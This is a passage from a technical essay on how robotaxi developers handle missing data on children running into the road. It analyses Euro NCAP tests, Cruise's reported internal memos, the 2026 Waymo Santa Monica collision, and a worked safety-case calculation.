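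Euro NCAP's main safeguard is random selection. Manufacturers must predict the result for every combination before testing starts, but they don't have to supply any evidence. The laboratory then randomly selects three combinations from the standard part of the child scenario and two from the extended part to test by day, and the same numbers at night. If the manufacturer didn't support its predictions with simulations and only one of the three standard tests confirms them, the car loses all the standard points for that scenario. This discourages false claims and makes it pointless to tune for a single speed, but manufacturers can still tune for the dummy, which is the same in every combination. Three runs are also far too few to establish a low miss rate.

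Petersson and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are simplified, and cite earlier studies in which systems did worse as the surroundings became more realistic or the clothing varied. They kept the tests simple because each added element multiplies the number of tests, and a variation is useful only if different laboratories can repeat it and get the same result. They think simulation could cover more cases once simulated sensors can reproduce what real ones do, but consider track tests the best available method until then. They also warn that designers have to balance braking for real dangers against false alarms, since a car that brakes for every figure beside the road would score well in these tests but be dangerous in traffic.

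These are good reasons not to put every kind of clutter on the track, but weaker reasons to use a single child dummy. A laboratory could keep several dummies in different sizes and clothes, choose one on the day of the test, and publish its exact appearance afterwards so that others could repeat the test. Manufacturers would then have to build a detector that finds children they have not filmed, as the car must do on the road.

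## Cruise and the children its data did not cover

Companies also run their own track tests but usually keep the results private. Some results from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, became public in November 2023, when Sam Biddle of The Intercept published *Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children — and Kept Them on the Streets*. Biddle had obtained internal safety assessments and chat logs, a rare example of what engineers write when their data lack children and the cars are already on the road.

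### What the internal documents reportedly contained

According to Biddle, Cruise staff wrote that their cars met small children too rarely to estimate the risk from those encounters. The company lacked data on children who suddenly leave an adult's side, fall over, ride bicycles or wear costumes. Staff also wrote that the cars might not take extra care around children. After one simulation, they could not rule out that a car driving itself would have hit a child. In another test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with a side mirror at 28 mph (45 km/h).

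The dummy test is the most informative of these because the detector worked, so the test would be counted as a success in a miss rate. The side mirror hit the dummy as the car drove past, so the car probably left too little room or did not slow down enough for a small child beside its path. More images of toddlers would not correct that. The software that plans the car's path would have to leave children more room.

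The simulation result is weaker evidence of a fault, since "could not rule out" is not a prediction that the car would hit the child. But a safety case needs evidence that the car is safe, and this result does not provide any.

Some of the missing data could have been collected. Nobody could safely film a child running in front of a fast car, but a crew could film a child in a costume or on a bicycle on a closed street. Eight years before the Cruise documents came out, Korosec (2015) reported in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* that Google was already teaching its prototypes to recognise children in Halloween costumes and drive more cautiously around them.

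### Cruise's reply

Cruise said that the report misrepresented its practice, and that its cars did detect children and take appropriate care around them. A spokesperson told Biddle that the software had sometimes failed to classify children as children, which is different from failing to detect them. The company also said it had found in simulation that its cars sometimes briefly lost track of children at the roadside, and had fixed the problem.

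The distinction between detecting and classifying is fair, because a car that detects a child but mislabels them will still brake. Detectors do miss children more often than adults, though, and if a car's extra caution depends on the label "child", it won't slow down in advance for a mislabelled child who may bolt. Cruise's cars could therefore have detected nearly every child and still lacked the extra caution that the staff were worried about, so the reply addresses the concern about detection better than the concern about caution.

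Readers can see only Biddle's extracts and Cruise's statements. Other internal documents may have contained better evidence, so the judgements below apply only to what Biddle reported.

### Fewer cars by day

Biddle reported that Cruise ran fewer driverless cars during the day to avoid encountering children, and that this was described in a safety memo as effective at reducing the overall risk. Engineers call this a compensating measure, one that reduces the harm from a fault without repairing it.

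The time of day belongs to the operational design domain, and Cruise (2022) listed daytime and night-time separately when it applied to expand its service. A full restriction would have kept driverless cars off the streets by day. Running fewer of them is only a partial one, because every car still out at four in the afternoon drives in the conditions its makers are worried about. The effect is easiest to see in the expected number of collisions:

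collisions = hours driven × dart-outs per hour × probability of hitting the child

Cruise's measure lowers the first factor for daytime driving but does not change the third, so a child who runs out in front of one of the remaining cars is no safer than before.

How much the measure helps depends on when children are outside. In the next table, each car drives 12 hours by day or 12 hours by night, and dart-outs occur once per 10,000 hours of daytime driving, the rate assumed earlier for all driving. The two right-hand columns differ only in the rate at night. All the rates are invented for illustration.

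| Cars by day / by night | Days between dart-outs if the night rate is 1/20 of the day rate | Days between dart-outs if it is 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 / 200 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 100 / 300 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 50 / 150 | 14 | 10 |
| 0 / 300 | 56 | 11 |

Moving 100 cars from day to night cuts the number of dart-outs by 45% in one case and by 30% in the other. Taking every car off the streets by day helps a great deal if children are almost never out at night, and much less if they often are. A developer who relies on such a measure therefore needs counts of children by hour, season and street. "Daytime" is a crude substitute, because in December the sun sets in San Francisco before five, when many children are still on their way home, and children in Halloween costumes are out after dark.

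Cruise could have counted children with its own cars, but only if the software recognised them. A classifier that mistakes children for adults will undercount children at every hour, and if it does worse in the dark, the undercount will be larger at night. People would have to check a sample of the video before anyone could trust the counts.

Public fleet figures cannot confirm the memo. The Associated Press article *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* reports that in August 2023 Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had asked for the cut after two crashes. Neither the DMV nor Cruise mentioned children. The cut was 50%, which implies that Cruise had been running about 100 cars by day and 300 at night. TTNews, a trade news site, gives 300 by day and 100 at night, and has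 probably swapped the two.

Cruise's fleet was three times as large at night as during the day, which fits what Biddle reported but also has a commercial explanation. Until that month, Cruise could charge for driverless rides only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

Slowing the cars down would have been better than running fewer of them, because it lowers the probability of hitting the child. With 0.4 seconds of processing time on a dry road, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 28 mph and about five from 15 mph. Cruise could have applied a lower speed limit near schools and beside parked cars at any hour, without knowing when children were nearby.

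### One collision in 300 million miles

Cruise also told Biddle that its latest assessment, from the summer of 2023, put the risk at one collision with a child per 300 million miles of fleet driving. The company said it had improved on that since, and that none of its cars had ever hit a child on the road.

Cruise's cars had driven a little over 3 million autonomous miles in San Francisco by August 2023, according to the Associated Press. By the rule of three, 3 million miles without hitting a child would show only that the rate was below one collision per million miles, which is 300 times Cruise's figure of one per 300 million. Demonstrating Cruise's figure by driving alone would have taken 900 million such miles. The figure must therefore come from a model or an extrapolation, and it depends on assumptions that Cruise did not publish.

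The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the physics. At an average of 12 mph, 300 million miles takes 25 million hours, which would include 2,500 dart-outs at the assumed rate. Even if driving mostly at night cut that number by three quarters, the cars could hit only about one child in 600 for the estimate to hold. A car at 28 mph can't avoid a child who appears ten metres ahead, however good its software is. Either dart-outs at such short range are much rarer than assumed here, or the cars would usually have been going much more slowly, or the estimate was too optimistic.

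A rate per fleet mile also falls when a company adds miles at night, even if the cars drive as before. If three quarters of the miles were at night and no children were out then, one collision with a child per 300 million fleet miles would be one per 75 million daytime miles. A reviewer should ask for the daytime rate, and preferably for the rate per encounter with a child.

### What the federal investigation asked for

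NHTSA opened investigation PE23-018 on 16 October 2023, three weeks before Biddle's report. NHTSA's *PE23018 Open Resume* (2023) cites concern that Cruise's cars might not exercise appropriate caution around pedestrians. The agency had two crash reports from Cruise in which pedestrians were injured, and two videos from public websites. According to 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians*, one of the videos shows a Cruise car accelerating into a crosswalk while two women and two children are slowly crossing. These children were walking with adults, so a shortage of data on children running into traffic would not explain the car's behavior.

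After Biddle's report, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), dated 27 November, required documents on how well the system could identify children and predict their behaviour. The same item covered people in unusual poses, such as someone who has fallen, and people in unusual clothing. These overlap closely with the gaps Biddle had listed.

Answers to other items would have shown the evidence behind any rationale. NHTSA asked for every relevant test and simulation, including drafts, with the threshold values Cruise had used to judge safety. It also asked for the metrics Cruise used to decide that a car was ready to drive without a human on board. For each incident, Cruise had to list the people and vehicles involved by type, state how many the system had classified correctly throughout, and explain why it had failed on the rest. The deadline was 8 January 2024, and failing to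 answer fully could cost Cruise up to $26,315 per violation per day.

These documents would be very useful to an independent reviewer of a data gap, but Cruise could request confidential treatment for its answers, and the investigation ended without a public finding on children. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) states that Cruise identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these were collisions, three of them with injuries, and the car took avoiding action in all five. The summary does not give the pedestrians' ages, so it cannot show whether children were more at risk than adults. In the Indianapolis driving study, 16 of the 773 potential conflicts involved children on their own. The same share of Cruise's 1,113 reports would be about 23.

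NHTSA closed the investigation on 14 January 2025 because Cruise had recalled its software over what the cars did after a collision and no longer had any cars on public roads. Closing the case was reasonable with no cars left to correct, but neither reason concerned children, so the closure did not clear Cruise of the charge that its cars took too little care around them.

### The dragging of a pedestrian in October 2023

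The recall came from a different failure. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe performance and misrepresented safety information among the grounds.

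The victim was an adult, and the recall corrected the decision to pull over after a crash, so neither the accident nor the recall is evidence about how the cars responded to children. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved Cruise's technical work into its own driver-assistance programme.

### Whether the memos were an adequate rationale

Cruise's staff did some things well. They identified the gap, listed the missing behaviours, ran tests and recorded unfavourable results. Many developers who rely on public data sets could not list in the same detail what those data lack.

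The reported memos do not justify driving without a human on board. Low exposure explains why Cruise had little data on children, but it does not show that the cars could handle them safely. The evidence on that point was one inconclusive simulation and one collision with a dummy. Running fewer cars by day could make up for this only if the remaining risk was small enough. To establish that, Cruise needed a risk limit set in advance and reliable counts of children by hour. If the 300 million miles were meant to show that the risk was small enough, someone outside Cruise should have been able to check the calculation.

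A reviewer should have rejected this rationale for daytime driving without a human on board. The reviewer might have accepted a narrower one, for example for driving only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., if Cruise had provided counts showing that children were nearly absent at those hours and a test showing that the car left enough room for the few who were present. Cruise could meanwhile have kept driving by day with a human at the wheel, which would also have added to its data on children.

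### Who outside the company could have judged them

Two agencies regulated robotaxis in California in 2023. The DMV approved the operational design domain and oversaw driving safety. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licensed the passenger service, and on 10 August it let Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours.

CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) shows that little of that decision concerned children in the road. Commission staff reviewed a passenger safety plan, which covers things like how riders find the right car and get help during a trip. The commission had set no criteria for how well the cars had to drive, and it declined to alter the domain that the DMV had approved. It was encouraged that Cruise had reported only five collisions under its existing permit, none with injuries. But that permit covered only part of the city from 10 p.m.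 to 6 a.m., when very few children are outside, so the record provided almost no evidence about children during the day.

San Francisco's transport agencies had asked for readiness metrics that the public could inspect for 30 days before any expansion, and for a ban on driverless service downtown and at peak hours. The commission treated these requests as policy objections outside the scope of the procedure. It also rejected the city's estimate of Cruise's injury rate, because extrapolating from less than a million miles to 100 million introduced too much error. That objection was sound, but it applies just as much to a company that extrapolates from a few million miles to 300 million. The city could not have checked Cruise's figures, because the company had submitted much of its operating data as confidential and the public saw only redacted versions.

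That left the DMV and NHTSA. The DMV could have asked for the internal assessments before it approved daytime driving. NHTSA could compel Cruise to produce them, but did so only after the cars were on the road. Unless Cruise chose to show the DMV what its staff had written, no outside body in practice had both the assessments and the power to refuse approval.

California has since changed its rules. A background paper for a hearing of the California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), calls the rules of 28 April 2026 the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that manufacturers must now submit "a structured safety case" to obtain a permit. They must also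 complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for light vehicles. At 12 mph, that takes about 4,200 hours. At the assumed rate, there is a two-in-three chance that those hours include no dart-out, so the evidence on children will have to come from the safety case.

The DMV can also limit fleet size, location, speed and the weather in which vehicles operate, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. It could therefore order a smaller fleet, as Cruise reportedly chose for itself, but lower speeds near schools would protect children better. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the CPUC's separate requirements are unchanged, so the DMV still has to catch a weak argument about children.

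## The Waymo collision with a child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car was driving past the school at drop-off time, whereas Cruise had reportedly run fewer cars by day to avoid children. According to Waymo, the car detected the girl at once and braked hard but could not stop in time. The collision is therefore better evidence about approach speed than about detection.

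### What the investigators recorded

The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles. The board's investigators had video from a school surveillance camera and from the car.

At about 8:30 a.m. the car, a Jaguar with nobody inside, had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left and drove north along 24th Street at 17 mph (27 km/h), in clear weather on a dry road. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one through the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She crossed "at a rapid pace" between her vehicle and the tall SUV ahead of it, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight.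 She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

The child came from the car's left, so she had crossed most of its width before it reached her. She would have cleared it with another fraction of a second.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's own investigation, describes the SUV as double-parked. NTSB's account that the SUV was waiting in the queue is more likely to be right, because NTSB's investigators had the video. If so, this was the kind of case suggested by the crashes Petersson and colleagues reviewed, in which slowing down only beside parked vehicles would not help.

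The speed limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The NTSB does not give the car's speed inside that zone. The car could have left the zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently to 17 mph, or it could already have been going faster than 15 mph inside it.

### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), published five days after the collision, Waymo puts the impact speed at under 6 mph and states that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The NTSB's report confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no impact speed, so the other two figures come only from Waymo.

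The 14 mph figure comes from a computer model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a driver who is always attentive and never distracted or tired (Waymo, 2022). No real driver is like that all the time, so the comparison is demanding.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes the model. Analysts mark the moment when something surprising begins, such as a child emerging, and the moment when the danger is clear. The longer the interval between the two, the longer the model driver takes to respond. Waymo fitted this relationship to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. Once the model driver responds, it brakes, with deceleration increasing at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². The simulation also covers braking while swerving left or right.

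Based on these braking figures, the model driver brakes for 0.3 seconds and covers 2.1 metres while slowing from 17 to 14 mph. A car braking in the same way takes 0.7 seconds and 4.1 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, as the Waymo did. If neither swerved, the model driver started braking about two metres later than the Waymo, which at 17 mph is a quarter of a second.

A computer could plausibly react a quarter of a second faster than an attentive person. But the estimated impact speed is sensitive to small errors in the response time. If the model driver had responded a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would have been between 11 and 12 mph, and a tenth of a second later it would have been about 16 mph. The response time depends partly on the start of the surprise, which analysts place by hand. Wessling (2026), in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*, points out that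 the 14 mph estimate is hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

Waymo also calls the model peer-reviewed. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reproduces Waymo's link for this claim, which leads to a 2022 post on the company's own blog. The engineering society SAE scheduled the paper by Scanlon and colleagues (2026) for publication on 7 April, ten weeks after Waymo made the claim. Waymo may have meant the separate work on response times, which could have been reviewed earlier.

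### What the model leaves out

The model driver approaches the girl at 17 mph because the Waymo car did. Scanlon and colleagues model only how a driver avoids a collision by braking or swerving in an emergency. They warn against using the results to judge how well a driver avoids the conflict in the first place, for example by slowing down where the view is blocked. Waymo's blog post does not mention this limit.

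The paper's results show how important a car's driving is before an emergency begins. Scanlon and colleagues simulated 36 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, putting Waymo's car in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. Its ordinary driving prevented 20 of them without any emergency manoeuvre. Emergency reactions prevented another 12 with Waymo's software and 10 with the model driver. In one crash, the model driver did slightly worse than the real driver, who had been driving just below the speed limit. The model driver had to start at the limit because Waymo's car did.

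Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same point about Santa Monica in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). He argued that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand, or taken another route, and so avoided the panic stop. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release the video so others could see what the girl was doing before she emerged. Neither criticism shows that the 14 mph figure is wrong. Koopman objects that it covers a narrower question than whether the car drove carefully.

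The same limit affects Waymo's tests before it releases software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company compared its software with the model driver in more than 13,000 simulated scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. To pass, the software must cause no more collisions and no more serious injuries than the model driver in each group of scenarios. The standard is stricter for children in one respect, because a collision with a child counts as a serious injury if the estimated probability of one is at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for other pedestrians.

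On these criteria, a replay of Santa Monica would not count against the software, because Waymo's car hits the girl at a lower speed than the human driver it is compared with. If the car had approached at 25 mph, the test would have compared it with a human also driving at 25 mph, so the test cannot detect that a car was going too fast to begin with. Kusano and colleagues describe the test as one of several methods, so Waymo may check approach speeds with another.

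In June 2026 Waymo introduced a successor called ReD (Reference Driver), which it presents as a benchmark for a careful, competent human driver (Waymo, 2026). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. ReD simulates how a driver handles uncertainty about what other people intend to do, according to Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*. Its biggest difference, according to the news report *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), is that it can reproduce the driver's behaviour leading up to a crash.

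Waymo could run ReD from the moment the car turned into 24th Street. If the simulated driver also drove at 17 mph beside the queue, Waymo would have a much better argument than it has now. If the simulated driver slowed down, the 14 mph figure would lose most of its value as a defence.

### How much slower would have been enough

The formula for impact speed from the track tests, √(v² − 2ad), also applies here, where v is the speed when braking starts, a is a constant deceleration and d is the braking distance. For Waymo's car, 2ad = 17² − 6² = 253, in mph squared. A car that started braking at the same point with the same deceleration would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling below √253, or about 15.9 mph. For the model driver, who braked later, 2ad is only 17² − 14² = 93.

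| Speed when braking starts | Impact speed if the car brakes where Waymo's did | Impact speed if it brakes where the model driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 23 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 18 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | 2 mph | 13 mph |
| 15 mph | No impact | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | No impact | 7 mph |
| 9 mph | No impact | No impact |

If the car had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet, it would have stopped about a foot short of the girl. Driving that distance at 15 mph instead of 17 takes an extra 0.2 seconds.

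A margin of 30 centimetres is too small to rely on, but most of the simplifications make the threshold of 15.9 mph too low. Waymo gives the impact speed as under 6 mph, and at 5 mph the threshold would be 16.2 mph. A slower car also covers less ground while its software reacts, so it would start braking further from the girl. She had almost crossed in front of the car, so a car arriving slightly later might have missed her even without stopping fully. The threshold could also be too high, mainly because the 17 mph figure is rounded. If the true speed was 16.6 mph, the threshold would be 15.5 mph.

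The last column of the table shows that an attentive human who had slowed to about 11 mph beside the queue would have hit the girl no harder than Waymo's car did, and one driving at 9 mph would have stopped. Waymo's claim to have outperformed a human holds only if the human also drives past the queue at about 17 mph.

Many people would have driven faster. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit in school zones, unlike many humans, and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision. The table supports his point about severity, since even a car with Waymo's reactions would have hit the girl at 19 mph if it had been driving at the legal limit of 25 mph.

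Choosing a safe speed was therefore an available safeguard in addition to early detection. While the Suburban was hiding the girl, no camera could have shown her whole body, however many running children the training data contained. But the car could detect a queue of vehicles near a school at half past eight, and a developer can use that information to choose a speed at which the car can stop for someone it cannot yet detect.

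### Whether the car showed appropriate caution

NHTSA opened its investigation, PE26001, on 28 January. It covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school during drop-off. It also plans to examine how the system is meant to behave in and near school zones, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

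The notice lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all reasons to slow down before the girl appeared. Santa Monica police said she entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*. That may matter for legal fault, but it does little to excuse the approach speed, because children near schools often cross where they should not.

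The notice does not define "appropriate" numerically. If it means obeying the speed limit, the car was well within the limit at the point of impact, but its speed in the 15 mph zone remains an open question. If it means driving as a careful person would, the answer depends on evidence about how careful people drive past that school at that hour. It could also mean being able to stop for any child who might emerge, but that would require driving at walking pace beside some queues and would be hard to apply across a city.

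Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers on comparable roads, based on more than 220 million miles up to March. But this figure covers all pedestrians at all hours, so a fleet could achieve it and still drive too fast past schools in the morning, because those trips make up a tiny share of the miles.

By early December 2026, NTSB had not determined the probable cause and NHTSA had not announced a conclusion. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the NHTSA investigation on 9 November but reported no outcome.

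### What one recorded event adds to a data set

A detector's success with one child is very weak evidence that it is reliable. If it finds the only child in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The girl was probably in view for about a second, or some 30 frames, which add little variety to a training set because they all show the same child in the same clothes.

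Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo builds a set of scenarios around a real event by changing the speeds or positions of the people and vehicles. With the Santa Monica recording, engineers could make the girl emerge half a second later, replace the Suburban with a van, or test every approach speed from 10 to 25 mph. Varying the approach speed would be especially useful because it tests a decision the car makes before any child is visible.

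The recording could also help validate the simulator. Waymo checks its simulations against about 70 track scenarios with mannequins, which move less naturally than a child. Its engineers could simulate the Santa Monica collision and check against the recording when the car detects the girl, when it brakes and how fast it is going at impact.

Before the launch in San Francisco, Waymo's scenarios included pedestrians appearing from behind parked vehicles, and the team had added more with double-parked ones. When the team reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on test drives, it found that 106 were not yet covered and added scenarios for them. Waymo may not have had a scenario with a child coming out of a queue, but it had similar ones. More examples of this kind would not have prevented the collision unless they led the car to slow down.

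Waymo's fleet has probably recorded many more children who ran into the road and were not hit. At an average of 12 mph and the rate assumed earlier, 220 million miles would include about 1,800 dart-outs. KQED reports that, according to federal records, the Santa Monica collision was only the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child. The recordings in which the car stopped in time would be more useful for training and testing than this one collision, if someone has found and labelled them.

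After recording an error and changing the software, a company still needs a test that shows the change worked. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses, and said it had already installed the fix by mid-November. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA has since found that most of the violations happened after that, and is now investigating whether the fix was adequate. This is a reason to doubt Riggs's expectation that the fleet will learn as it grows, so that after a software fix it "shouldn't repeat the same error twice".

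### Whether other developers can use it

Other developers have had to rely on written accounts of the collision. Waymo had not published its video when Wessling and Cummings raised the matter in the days afterward, and there is good reason to be careful with the footage, which shows an injured nine-year-old. Even if Waymo released the video, it would not include everything the car's other sensors recorded.

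They could reconstruct the event without the footage, though. NTSB has published the street layout, the order of the vehicles, the weather and the car's speed. It has not published how fast the girl was moving, how wide the gap between the vehicles was, how far away the car was when she first became visible, or when the car began to brake. With these numbers, any developer could build the scenario in a simulator or stage it on a track with a dummy.

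Organisations already exchange driving scenarios through Safety Pool, a database that Kusano and colleagues mention. Waymo could contribute the four numbers there without identifying the girl, and the NTSB could include them in its final report.

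## A worked rationale for a missing scenario

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis on residential streets. It trained its pedestrian detector on clips like those in JAAD, but none of its training clips shows a child running out from between parked cars. Cruise's staff reportedly described a similar gap in detail but had little evidence that their cars could cope with it. This company must document such evidence before its fleet starts driving 50 million kilometres a year.

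No published standard sets out a form for such a rationale. The draft below combines the guidance with lessons from the cases described so far, and its figures are invented.

| Element | What the company writes | Basis in published guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Two people watched all 350 clips. None shows a child running into the road from between parked or queuing vehicles. | AMLAS requires a systematic search for areas the data do not cover. |
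| Reasons and attempts | Filming a real dart-out would endanger a child. A search of 30,000 hours of fleet video found none. | AMLAS requires a justification and a log of decisions, but no particular attempts. |
| Frequency and severity | One such dart-out per million km, or 50 a year. Any contact with a child counts as a failure. | AMLAS leaves this to the safety analysis of the whole vehicle. |
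| Substitute evidence | 300 varied trials with child dummies and simulated children, without a failure. | AMLAS requires substitute data and a check of how they differ from reality. |
| Restrictions | At most 15 km/h, and at least two metres away, when passing parked or queuing vehicles. No service on narrower streets or slippery roads. | ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report known limits. The choice of restriction is theirs. |
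| Residual risk | At most 0.5 collisions a year, against a limit of 0.1. | ISO 21448 requires acceptance criteria set in advance. |
| Acceptance | The head of vehicle safety decides after an outside assessor's review. | UL 4600 provides for an independent assessor. Naming one decision-maker is an addition. |
| Reopening | Any contact with a running child, ten dart-outs within 5 million km, or a new camera or detector. | UL 4600 requires indicators that test the claims on the road. |

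On these figures, the company can't launch the full fleet, because 0.5 collisions a year is five times its own limit. The draft is still useful because a reviewer can see which number misses its target and what would change it.

### Finding and describing the gap

If annotators have labelled every clip, software can search for gaps. At the Dutch research organisation TNO, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, sort recorded events into categories, such as "cut in" (another vehicle moves into the lane ahead), and attach tags, such as "actor at left". The company could do the same for pedestrians, with a category for people who cross away from a crossing and tags for children and runners. If N(L, C) is the number of events in category C with tag L, and a developer wants n examples of each pairing, then

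coverage = sum of min(n, N(L, C)) over all pairings / (n × number of pairings)

Taking the minimum prevents a surplus in one pairing from offsetting a shortage in another. Suppose one category contains 25 children, 4 runners and 12 people who emerge from behind a vehicle. For n = 10, coverage is (10 + 4 + 10) / 30, or 80%. For n = 1, it is 100%, even if no child in the data runs out from behind a vehicle. If the company adds that missing combination as a fourth tag, coverage falls to 60% for n = 10 and 75% for n = 1.

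The measure can therefore be used to find only gaps that somebody has thought to define. De Gelder and colleagues applied it to more than 200,000 events from German motorways and reached 100% for n = 10. The recordings contain only cars and trucks, which is adequate for a motorway but would be useless for a street with children.

De Gelder and colleagues also measure how much of the recordings their categories cover. About 75% of the moments belonged to at least one category, and adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised this to 100% without any new data. This kind of check could flag a dart-out that annotators overlooked, but not one that no camera recorded. They leave measuring completeness to future research.

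Some coverage tools suggest which combinations to add. Sahu and Carlan give the example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow, and recommend filtering such suggestions by how likely they are in real life and how hard they are to acquire. A child running out between parked cars could be filtered out as both unlikely and hard to acquire. The company should therefore record every combination it filters out, with the reason, so that the gap stays visible.

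### Substitute evidence and restrictions

For dart-outs, the company needs test results from a car or a validated simulator in addition to a count of substitute images. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, gives an example in which pedestrians pushing bicycles had caused failures. The developers require enough training samples of such people, and the evidence is an analysis showing that they are not under-represented. This analysis covers only the data, and Picardi and colleagues separately require test results showing that the model meets its safety requirements.

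It also needs a speed at which the car can stop. In the track-test example above, the child came into view 2.0 metres from the middle of the car's path, with a one-metre gap between the car and the parked vehicles, and the car took 0.4 seconds to react. If a is the deceleration and u the child's speed, the car stops in time at any speed up to

v = 2a × (2.0 / u − 0.4)

With a two-metre gap, 2.0 becomes 3.0. On a dry road, the highest safe speeds are:

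| Gap to parked vehicles | Child at 3 m/s | Child at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 17 km/h | 6 km/h |
| 2 metres | 38 km/h | 22 km/h |

One extra metre of space more than doubles the safe speed, because the car detects the child earlier. The company's limit of 15 km/h leaves some margin for brakes that take time to reach full force. On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, even the two-metre gap allows only 7 km/h for the faster child, so the company suspends the service on such roads.

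The National Academies recommend this kind of caution more generally, saying that a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer. They also warn that software for recognising whether a car is within its operational design domain makes errors. The trials should therefore begin at normal speed, before the car reaches the parked cars, so that they also test whether it notices them, slows down and moves over.

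### From encounters to collisions per year

At one dart-out per million kilometres, a fleet that drives 50 million kilometres a year has 50 encounters a year. By the rule of three, 300 independent and representative trials without a failure put the failure probability at no more than 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. The fleet would then have at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 collisions a year, and the true number could be close to zero.

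To support the limit of 0.1 a year, the company has to show that the failure probability is at most 0.1/50, or 0.2%. That takes 3/0.002 = 1,500 trials without a failure.

The assumed rate of dart-outs matters just as much. The company searched 30,000 hours of video, which is 600,000 kilometres at 20 km/h, and found none. Even if the search would have caught every dart-out, the rate could be as high as 3/600,000, or five per million kilometres. At that rate there would be 250 encounters a year. After 300 trials, there could still be up to 2.5 collisions a year, and the company would need 7,500 trials to support the limit. To justify its assumption of one dart-out per million kilometres, it would have to check 3 million kilometres of video without finding any.

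A reviewer should watch for an easier way to meet the limit, which is to drive less. If the company cuts its fleet's driving to 10 million kilometres a year, it expects 10 encounters, and 300 trials are enough. But as with Cruise's daytime fleet, this doesn't make any single encounter safer, so the rationale should also limit the failure probability per encounter.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes global risk criteria from criteria for particular scenarios. A fleet can meet a global limit on injuries per million kilometres and still respond poorly in the rare cases where a child runs into the road.

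Hawkins and colleagues list an existing system, existing standards and the views of stakeholders as possible sources for the limit. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), UN Regulation 157 and the EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles both take human driving as the baseline. For dart-outs, a fair baseline would have to include how much a careful driver slows down beforehand.

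### When the trials are all alike

The calculation breaks down if the trials repeat one another. Suppose the outcome depends only on which child the car meets, so that repeating a run with the same child adds no information:

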